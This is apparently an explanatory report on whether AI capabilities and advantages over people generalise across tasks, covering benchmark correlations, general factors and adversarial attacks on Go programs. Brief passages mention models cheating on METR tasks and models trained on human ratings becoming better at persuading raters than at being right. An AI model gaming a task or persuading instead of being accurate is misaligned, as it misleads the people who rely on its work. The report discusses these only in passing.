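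In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared the words that people and models missed in the New York Times's Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters, always including one particular letter. They used results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles and ran 39 configurations of Qwen, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on the same puzzles. The rank correlation between how often people missed a word and how often models missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in rank.

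In one extreme disagreement, about 91% of players found the word "data", but the models missed it in 94% of attempts. Most of the configurations used Qwen models, which were much weaker than the other two, but this can't fully explain the gap. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, and only 12 of the 195 attempts to find it succeeded. Even if all 12 successes belonged to Claude and GPT-5-mini, those models missed the word in 33 of their 45 attempts, though they surely know it. Tuck and Verma suspect that models rely too much on which letter sequences look likely, but they did not test this. Players could also use hints, which probably raised their scores.

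Long words were harder than short ones for both people and models, but the size of the effect differed greatly. Between four-letter words and words of seven letters or more, players' success fell by a factor of 1.3, while the weakest models' success fell by a factor of up to 71. A simple test of whether the two effects agree in direction would have missed most of this difference.

*The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026) studied Dutch puzzles in which three clues lead to one word. The answer to one puzzle is *advocaat*, which is the name of a football coach and the Dutch word for both an egg-based drink and a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles and got 54% right on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.8%. The table shows how three models did on the puzzles, grouped by how many people had solved them.

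| Model | No one solved it | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Even Sol, which is far ahead of the people, failed 27.5% of the puzzles that no one solved and only 4.7% of those that everyone solved. Common words were also easier for both people and models. So human difficulty can remain informative after a model has overtaken people. But a puzzle that three people fail to solve may still be solvable by many Dutch speakers. If a third of them could solve it, all three people would still miss it about 30% of the time.

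The remaining study, *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), compared whole tasks instead of single words or puzzles. It gave people and nine language models the same text tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. With so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the true agreement could be weak or strong.

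The laboratory head can conclude from these studies that a task her staff find much harder than another will probably also be harder for the model, but she should expect many exceptions. The studies used word games and text tasks, so she can't use them to estimate how common the exceptions are in biology.

### Use the gap as a measure of difficulty

Exceptions help researchers find where an AI is unusually strong or weak. They can measure these exceptions as *residuals*, the differences between a model's actual success rate on each task and the rate predicted from how long the task takes people.

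The invented model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 77% on a one-hour task. If it passes only 40% of the time, the residual is −37 percentage points, so the task is harder for the AI than predicted from its human time. The residual can also be expressed as time. The curve predicts a 40% success rate on tasks of about 6.4 hours, so this one-hour task is as hard for the model as a typical 6.4-hour task. This form is easier to compare across tasks, because a residual in percentage points can be large in only one direction when the predicted rate is close to 0% or 100%.

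A negative residual means that the AI does worse on a task than it usually does on tasks that take people the same amount of time. The AI may still be better than people at that task. The residual also depends on the other tasks in the set. If an AI is equally bad at all of them, its horizon will be short, but its residuals will be close to zero.

Several kinds of error can produce a large residual. If the 40% comes from only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The human time may also be wrong. If the person who finished in an hour was unusually quick and most experts need three hours, the predicted success rate drops to 56% and the residual shrinks to −16 percentage points.

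Poor answer keys can create a gap in the other direction. In one of the *HUME* tasks, people sorted scientific papers into groups by subject, and two annotators agreed no better than chance. A paper on learning from sound and video, for example, could reasonably be grouped with machine learning, computer vision or audio processing. People scored 49.2 and the best model scored 84.6. El Assadi and colleagues argue that the model was probably reproducing patterns in the labels rather than understanding the papers better. They found that models did best relative to people on the tasks where people agreed least. Researchers should check whether competent people agree on the answers before treating a large gap as an AI advantage.

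### Look for the features that explain the residuals

If certain features made tasks easier or harder for AI systems, people could use them to correct predictions based on how long tasks take humans. Many observers believe that AI agents do best at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A researcher with access to METR's data tested this belief and found little support for it.

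The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each task and mark about 25 features as present or absent. These included whether an agent could easily check its score, whether the task resembled models' training data, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it. The researcher then compared the features with residuals averaged over four models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The researcher had named three combinations of features in advance as the most promising. Their effects were small, with wide margins of error, and one was in the opposite direction from what the researcher expected. In the wider set, only one feature had a significant effect in the expected direction. Models did somewhat better when known approaches were enough, but this result was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

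The researcher still believes that AI abilities are uneven and gives several reasons why the analysis may have missed the cause. GPT-5.4's ratings may have been wrong, and the researcher checked only some of them by hand. A yes-or-no rating is also crude for a feature like novelty. Cheating adds noise because a model that cheats scores zero on a task it might have solved honestly. Mistakes in the human times change the residuals directly. The cause may also involve several features that tend to occur together. The researcher guesses that models do best when a task resembles their training data or when they can improve a solution in small steps.

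The narrow choice of tasks is perhaps the best reason not to give up on the idea. A program can grade all of these tasks, so the analysis can't show what happens when no one can grade a task quickly, as with the laboratory head's plan. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing this by withholding the scoring method. The model's efficiency fell by about half, but they had too few tasks to be sure. The null result is good evidence that no simple feature explains most of the differences among METR's tasks, but weak evidence about experimental design.

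### Track cost and other features

Measuring difficulty by cost avoids some of the problems of timing people. The cost of a task is the hours people spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay, plus the price of the AI they use. People can work as they normally do, with AI help. A single figure can cover a team's work, including handovers and review, and it counts an expert's hour for more than a beginner's.

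The cost of doing a task with AI changes as AI improves, even if the task is no easier for an unaided person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes a scientist ten hours at $80 an hour and $40 of AI use, or $840 in total. A year later, a better model reduces this to three hours and $60 of AI use, or $300. Researchers could keep separate costs for each period, but they would then have to connect them to see a long trend. Cost is also a poor scale for measuring an AI's advantage over people, because it already includes the AI's contribution.

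The price customers pay for a task gives yet another scale. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of real freelance programming jobs and the amounts clients paid for them. These amounts had little to do with how hard the jobs were for models. A client may pay well for a simple but urgent repair.

Since no single scale is sufficient, researchers can reasonably record several features of each task: how long it takes a person, its cost, its value, and how much help a person had to give the AI. They can then see which features predict success and where the predictions still go wrong. Demand profiles do this more systematically by rating tasks on the abilities they require. But people can't intuitively grasp a task's position on eight scales at once, and a formula that combines eight features can fit past results well and still predict new ones badly.

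The laboratory head will have far fewer tasks than METR, so she should keep her list short. She could time her staff on thirty routine tasks, run the model on the same ones, and note whether each gives a clear result within a day. If the model does worse than human time predicts mainly on tasks with slow or ambiguous results, she has a reason to lower her estimate for the four-month plan. If there is no pattern to where it does worse, human time is still the best scale she has, and she should allow a wide margin of error.

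## Test whether models that are good at one task are good at others

Suppose the laboratory head can choose among several models with published scores in mathematics and programming, but nobody has scored them on designing experiments. If she picks the model with the best published scores, she relies on the ranking inference. Researchers test this inference with large tables of scores that have a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

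### From a table of scores to a general factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 table with 12 benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and paid professional work. The table has 96 complete rows, though some are the same model at different reasoning-effort settings. The calculation has four steps.

1. Put the benchmarks on the same scale. For each benchmark, subtract the models' average score and divide by the standard deviation: *z* = (score − average) / standard deviation. A *z* of 1 means that a model is one standard deviation better than the average model.
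2. Correlate each pair of benchmarks. The correlation *r* is the average, over all models, of a model's *z* on one benchmark times its *z* on the other. It is 1 if the two sets of *z*-scores match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. All 66 pairs in Zhu's table had positive correlations, and the average rank correlation was 0.79.
3. Find the *first principal component*. This is the weighted sum of the 12 *z*-scores on which the models differ most, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its variance is the first *eigenvalue*, *λ*₁. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total is 12 and the component's share is *λ*₁ / 12. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, which is 79.4% of the total.
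4. Compare the result with chance. *Parallel analysis* repeats the calculation on random tables of the same shape. The first eigenvalue was below 1.79 in 95% of the random tables, so 9.53 is far too large to be an accident. The second eigenvalue, 0.91, fell short of its own threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only one dimension.

The share in step 3 follows almost directly from the correlations. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, then

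share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%, close to what Zhu found. If the benchmarks are unrelated, it gives 8% for a table of 12 and 20% for a table of five, so the same percentage is weaker evidence that the benchmarks are related when the table is small.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, treats each *z*-score as the model's score on the factor multiplied by a *loading* (how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor), plus a part specific to that benchmark. If one factor has positive loadings on all the benchmarks and accounts for much of the variation, it is a general factor.

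### How often two models change places

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

A correlation is hard to act on, but it can be converted into the chance that the better of two models at one task is also better at another. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, this chance is

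1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / *π*

A rank correlation of 0.79 then corresponds to about an 80% chance that the model that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other, and a correlation of 0.68 to about a 75% chance. So if the laboratory head takes two models at random and picks the one that scores higher on one benchmark, it will be the worse one on a benchmark in another category about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if she tossed a coin.

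She can do better by using several benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, hid some of the scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, then predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points. The predictions put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, with a five-point allowance for near ties.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, similarly combines scores from 41 benchmarks to place models on a single scale of general capability. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The index's median rank correlation with the 41 benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46. A single number also can't show that a model is unusually good at one thing and poor at another.

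### What the studies found

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and psychologists have studied this pattern since. Two early studies reached different conclusions about whether language models show it too.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors were only moderately correlated, and the statistical model fitted poorly, as one would expect with so few language models. Still, the results suggest that models trained to follow instructions tend to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50).

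In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor among 591 models, plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Their choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. They didn't test next-word prediction, and nine of their 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU. Their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test.

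Newer studies mostly find one dominant dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, factor-analyzed scores from the same leaderboard Zhu used. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated principal components for a much smaller group of models, released between 2023 and 2025.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the largest dimension |
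|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained a smaller share of the variance, only about half, probably in part because the tests were more varied. They included understanding videos, operating a computer and playing a game about building factories.

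Epoch AI's second component was only just distinguishable from noise, but it was interpretable. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), models rank in nearly the same order on most subjects as they do overall, but in a different order on a smaller group of subjects.

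### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven models from the following six months, it accounted for 77%. He thinks that companies at first all trained larger models on more text, so their models improved at everything together, and that they then began to specialise, with models that reason at length, use tools or concentrate on code.

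This is plausible, but seven models are very few, and one unusual model could account for much of the change. On four of the benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to establish a second factor. Parallel analysis found no second factor in either of the earlier periods.

Higher scores could also explain the fall. The average score rose from 59% in the earlier group of seven to 80% in the later one. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink and random differences matter more, which lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised. Zhu's table from July 2026 gives no sign that the general factor has since disappeared, though it uses different benchmarks and its models were not all released within a few months of each other.

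Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative. Arithmetic alone would produce most of this negative correlation, though Krakauer reads it as evidence of trade-offs, in which models that gain in knowledge lose in programming. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. If the remaining variation is spread evenly across the benchmarks, the correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

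### Check what else could produce a general factor

#### Models released years apart

Newer models are better at almost everything, so a table that covers several years can show a strong correlation between tasks that have little to do with each other. In an invented example, two old models score 20 and 30 on task A and 30 and 20 on task B. Two new models score 80 and 90 on A and 90 and 80 on B. The correlation across all four is 0.95, but within each pair, the model that is better at A is worse at B. Someone who used the A scores to choose between the two new models for task B would pick the worse one.

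Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating how scores rise with release date and analysing only what remains. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu did it, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points. A general factor remains among models of the same age, but it is probably weaker. The correction may remove too much, because newer models really are more capable.

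Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models on 19 short reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once he removed the effect of size. By the earlier formula, the chance that the better of two models at one task is also better at another falls from about 73% to 67%. The size-adjusted figure is a more useful guide than Epoch AI's correlations for a buyer comparing models of similar size, although short tasks are noisy, which lowers correlations.

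Kearns's factor analysis first found one factor that explained 72% of the common variation. His preferred analysis, which accounts for model size, found two large factors that explained 41% and 36%, and he attributes the change to separating size from ability. But he had also rescaled the scores, which stretched differences near the top and bottom. When he rescaled them without accounting for size, he got almost the same two factors, so the rescaling seems to be responsible. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead made the first factor more dominant. The number of abilities a study finds can depend on the choice of unit, just as the size of a gap does.

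#### Missing scores

Few models have been tested on every benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for only 23.3% of the combinations in their table. Epoch AI filled the gaps in its own table using the five most similar models. This can create agreement between benchmarks where there is none, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks would also have similar scores on the rest.

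But filling in scores can't explain the general factor, since Zhu and Krakauer used only models with a score on every benchmark and still found a dominant first component. However, only 96 of the 421 model configurations in Zhu's data had all 12 scores, and these may not be typical of the rest. Similarly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check their predictions only against published scores, and unpublished scores may be harder to predict.

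#### The choice of benchmarks

A benchmark is useful to developers if better models get better scores on it. If a test ranked the strongest models below the weakest, many people would assume it was broken, and it might never appear on a leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac removed questions that models with higher total scores were no more likely to get right. This is normal practice in psychology and makes a test more reliable, but it also removes some of the questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones.

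The tables also consist mostly of tasks that are easy to score. The best evidence that the ranking extends beyond such tasks comes from four benchmarks in Zhu's table that imitate paid work or involve using tools over many steps. Scores on these four correlated nearly as strongly with the academic tests as with one another, and the four did not form a separate factor. Models' average scores on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in their scores on these four.

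Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. Models therefore seem to have particular strengths that the average doesn't capture, but accounting for them improves the prediction only slightly. Even this small gain disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

### One ability or many

Developers try to improve their models at everything at once, which is perhaps the hardest confound to remove. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on them all because customers want them all. A company with more money and better engineers would then lead in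 many areas even if no common ability connected them.

Both explanations predict roughly the same table of scores, but they differ about tasks that no developer has worked on. If the deep explanation is right, the best model at mathematics and programming is probably also the best at designing experiments, even if nobody trained it for that. If the contingent explanation is right, the laboratory head should ask which companies have trained their models on laboratory work.

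Epoch AI sees its second component as some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on models that write code as agents, and those models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if training on one task improved all the others. But this spending is weak evidence, because a company might buy such material to gain a small advantage in one industry even if most of a model's ability there came from general training.

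Testing models on an unusual task that nobody had trained them for could help to separate the explanations. If their scores still followed the general factor, this would favour the deep explanation. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention, so the unusual tests that people hear about may be a biased sample.

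The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes fairly close to this. They adapted three of psychologists' tests of reasoning, memory and mental flexibility, and gave them to ten models. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, a set of picture puzzles in which the model has to find the missing figure in a pattern.

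Ten models are too few to establish this exception, though it looks important. Even if the calculation included all ten, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The researchers had also switched off reasoning for two of the models on these puzzles, because those two used up their output limits, so conditions were not quite the same throughout the comparison.

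Training experiments would be more informative than correlations. A researcher could train copies of one model on different subjects and measure how much each copy improves at the others. Kordi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with levels of difficulty instead of subjects, and the benefits usually faded as the gap between the training and test levels grew. This result fits the contingent explanation better, but they used small models and did not test transfer between subjects.

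The truth may also lie between the two. In a debate about human intelligence that Krakauer recounts, Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor could arise without any general ability. If each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests draw on some of the same ones, their scores will be correlated. If the same is true of AI, training a model in programming would help it with experimental design to the extent that both need the same skills, such as keeping track of a long plan.

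### The general factor contains no human scores

Even a perfect general factor among models reveals nothing about whether they are better than people. In this invented example, three models and a group of people attempt tasks A and B:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 10 |
| Model Q | 60 | 20 |
| Model R | 80 | 30 |
| People | 50 | 90 |

Across the three models, scores on tasks A and B have a correlation of exactly 1, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. Model R is the best of the three at both tasks, but it scores 30 points above people on A and 60 points below them on B.

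The analysis doesn't detect this because its first step subtracts the models' own average from each score. The scores on both tasks become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the two tasks then look identical. The calculation doesn't use the people's scores, so the result would be the same if they had scored 5 on task B instead of 90. If B were experimental design, the laboratory head would be right to choose model R over the other two, but her own staff would do the job much better.

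## Test whether an advantage over people carries over

To test whether an AI's advantage over people on one task carries over to others, researchers need scores for people and models on the same tests. If it usually does, models that beat experts at science questions should also beat them at puzzles and long practical jobs. The most detailed comparison so far shows a different pattern for each skill, though it includes few human scores.

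### Put people and models on the same scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model one ability score and each benchmark one difficulty score, so whoever has the higher ability score has the higher expected score on every benchmark. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale as extra test-takers, but they don't fit on it, because most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The single-scale analysis therefore leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removes much of the evidence of human advantages.

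In September 2026, the researchers published a version that gives every test-taker four abilities. The test-takers include nine human groups: average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, a committee of each of these, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. The expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)))

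Here *θ*₁ to *θ*₄ are the test-taker's abilities, and *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the benchmark's loadings on them. *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *g* is the score from guessing.

Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 2, no guessing, and loadings of 1 on scientific knowledge and on practical work. A model with abilities of 4 and −1 has an expected score of 73%, and so does a scientist with 1.5 and 1.5. If the task instead needs both abilities at once, the chances of success on each are multiplied. With a difficulty of 1 for each ability, the model's expected score falls to 11% and the scientist's to 39%. Experimental design may well need both, since knowing the literature doesn't help much if the plan can't be carried out. The researchers also tried the multiplying version,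 but their calculation did not converge.

The researchers have scores for only 6% of the test-taker and benchmark pairs, or about six scores per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities fit so few scores equally well, so the researchers assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and that a committee is at least as good as its members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last, though the data can override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs of the calculation found the same four skills. The resulting four-skill model predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

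| Skill | Typical tests | Best models compared with people | Human scores on those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Ahead of all nine groups | Generalists, experts and a committee |
| Agentic work | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | None |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Ahead of average people, behind experts | Average people, committees and science graduates, but no experts |
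| Older question sets | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Behind people | Average people |

We can learn little from the result for older question sets because nobody has run those tests on the newest models. The result for scientific knowledge is much better supported, but the label "scientific knowledge" overstates what the tests measure. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups, including models that nobody would trust to run a laboratory. The researchers think the tests mainly reward recall across a whole field. The "domain experts" group also combines different specialists. Biologists answer the biology questions and chemists answer the chemistry questions, so no single person has the whole group's abilities.

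No expert took the puzzle tests, so the experts' lead on puzzles depends mostly on the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists. That is plausible, but a chemist may be no better at grid puzzles than any other graduate. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, a few days after this analysis, can't show whether experts lead, because the human baseline came from members of the public.

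#### What the forecasts are worth

The researchers also extended recent trends to estimate when models will pass each group. They expect the best models to match domain experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. On agentic work, they expect models to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027.

These dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently, on average 2.71 units lower on agentic work and 0.71 higher on puzzles. For comparison, the researchers count a model's ability as well estimated if the estimate's standard deviation is below 0.33. In these four runs, models will soon have passed every human group at agentic work but are still behind the average person at puzzles. The solution a run reaches can depend on where it started, so the six-to-four split does not mean the published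 dates have a 60% chance of being right.

The dates are therefore of little use for planning. They also assume that the trend of the past 18 months will continue, and the researchers have not yet checked whether the method would have predicted recent results from older data. The lead in scientific knowledge is more reliable, because the human groups moved by only 0.04 units there. A laboratory head could rely on the finding that models recall more science than her staff, but not on a date for when models will do better practical work than her staff.

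### Whether abilities go together as they do in people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, with 10 points for matching a well-educated adult on each. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. If a person is excellent at mathematics, it is a safe guess that she can also remember a conversation from yesterday, because she could not have learned mathematics without forming memories. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model, which acquires its mathematics during training and doesn't need to go on forming memories to use it. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may have a different profile.

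In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of guess more directly. They turned 13 psychological tests into text, gave them to 54 open models, and compared the results with data from earlier studies of people. They then looked at which scores were correlated.

Three of the tests measure working memory, and the same 345 people had taken two of them. In one, people repeat a list of digits. In the other, they watch a series of letters and report when the current letter matches the one two or three steps back. Scores on these two tests had a correlation of 0.317 among the people but only 0.076 among the models. In the Stroop test, people name a colour while ignoring a written word that may name a different colour. Scores on the Stroop and digit tests were almost uncorrelated in people (0.06) but had a correlation of 0.44 in models.

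The digit and Stroop scores are the better evidence of a difference. With 54 models, a correlation of 0.076 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.34, a range that includes the human figure. Hou and colleagues also tested whether the psychologists' categories, such as working memory and self-control, helped predict the scores of unfamiliar model families. They didn't reliably improve the predictions, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. So we can't assume that an advantage on one memory test extends to another, although this result doesn't prove that the categories are useless for models.

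Models can do better than people on one version of a test and worse on another. They repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to repeat three digits backwards, models were correct 61% of the time and people 96%. The digits stayed in view of the models, so repeating them forwards required only copying.

The study's findings are limited because it did not include the leading commercial models and no people took the text versions of the tests. Some of the differences between models and people are also smaller in larger models. On average, a conflicting word in the Stroop test raised the models' error rate by 32 percentage points more than it raised people's, but the gap was only about 4 points for models with at least 27 billion parameters. On the letter test, the large models still reported far more false matches than people did.

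### Predict from the source of the advantage

The digit lists suggest that we can better predict where an advantage will recur by asking what produces it. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) considers how a model could outperform people when it has only learned to predict what they would say. Several of his explanations, together with speed and search, lead to different predictions about where the advantage will recur.

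**Less noise.** People who answer the same question give different answers, and some of that variation is random. A model that consistently gives the average answer avoids it. The typical squared error of one person is

typical squared error = (shared error)² + (random spread)²

Suppose scientists overestimate the yield of a reaction by 5 points on average, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 12. Their typical error is then 13 points, while a model that learned only their average would be wrong by 5. If they overestimated by 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, their typical error would still be 13, but the model would be wrong by 12. This advantage should therefore recur where competent people disagree at random, and mostly disappear where they make the same mistake. The laboratory head can measure some of the randomness by having her staff judge the same gel images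 twice, a month apart.

Breadth of recall probably explains much of the model's lead in scientific knowledge. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that imitates them answers questions about fish like a fish biologist and questions about water like a hydrologist. This fits the GPQA scores, where the model is much further ahead of people from other fields than of specialists. The advantage should carry over to any task that needs published facts from several fields, such as checking whether a proposed drug has known side effects, but not to tasks where the important facts are unwritten, such as which of a laboratory's incubators runs warm. Cunningham also points out that the advantage depends on knowledgeable people doing most of the writing, which is not true of every subject.

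A model can beat every individual person over a whole set of questions just by averaging people's answers and covering more subjects than any one of them. To beat whoever does best on each question, it has to combine what different people know into an answer none of them had, find a pattern they missed, or use their knowledge in a way they can't.

**Speed.** An AI that works faster than people has an advantage wherever people run out of time or can make only a few attempts. The advantage is much smaller where most of the time is spent waiting for something else. If a scientist needs two weeks to design the experiments and the laboratory needs 16 weeks to run them, a model that designs them instantly cuts the total by only 11%. Models aren't fast at everything, either. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 3 of 10 points for speed, using tests that include reaction times.

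A Go program searches through many sequences of moves before it chooses a move. It can do this because the rules determine exactly what position follows each move and who wins at the end. Search should also work for other games, for formal proofs and for programs with good tests. It should work much less well for experiments, because simulations of a laboratory are inaccurate. In AISLE, GPT 5.5 did far better at optimising recipes in a simulator than on real equipment.

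**Knowledge from human judgements.** People often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Developers can therefore have people rate a model's outputs and train the model to get higher ratings. Cunningham cites work by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred such a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria, so the comparison may overstate the model's advantage. The advantage should recur for headlines, designs and explanations, which people can judge at a glance. But a model trained in this way learns what raters like, and it may become better at persuading them than at being right.

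These explanations also account for why simple statistical formulas beat experts at some clinical judgements in research that began in the 1950s, while computers took decades longer to match people at recognising images. Cunningham suggests that the formulas did well because those judgements involved only a few pieces of information. An image contains far more, so the advantage did not carry over, even though both tasks require a judgement from evidence.

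His 2023 essay concerns models that mostly imitate people. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems that a program can mark, which produces advantages that don't come from human answers. Those advantages should be largest on tasks that resemble the marked problems. Breadth of recall is the only source of an advantage that clearly applies to the four-month plan.

### A superhuman player that loses to weak play

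An advantage can also fail to carry over within a single task. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is stronger than any professional in ordinary play. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, therefore received a two-stone handicap and extra time when he played it in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). With that help, he won two of the three games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs can beat this opponent, but it wins against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the strategy also worked on other leading Go programs. Since KataGo beats professionals, these players can't be ranked in a single order by who beats whom.

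#### Three attempts to fix it

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences. For each, they trained new opponents against the improved program, which could examine up to 65,536 positions per move. KataGo itself needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

- *Extra practice on known weaknesses.* KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the losing positions to its training. The improved program stopped losing to the original opponent, but a newly trained one still won 56% of games against a version from May 2024.
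- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* The researchers trained an opponent and then trained the program to resist it, nine times over. The program lost only a few percent of games to opponents it had already met. The last opponent in the series, trained after the program's final round of defence, won 42%.
- *A different kind of neural network.* The researchers built a new program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual type of network was to blame. This program was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 positions per move to play like the top humans. Even with twice that number, it lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent.

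The defences did help. One new opponent beat the program from the repeated rounds in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Making the program resist opponents it had already met also took little computing, since training those opponents in the repeated rounds took 18 times as much. But this resistance did not extend to new opponents. Training the last one in the series took only 26% of the total computing that had gone into the program it played against.

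Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from how these programs learn. The programs play mostly against copies of themselves, so they rarely encounter positions that a strong player would never create. The guess is reasonable because changing the network did not remove the weakness, but the researchers have not tested it directly.

#### What an average leaves out

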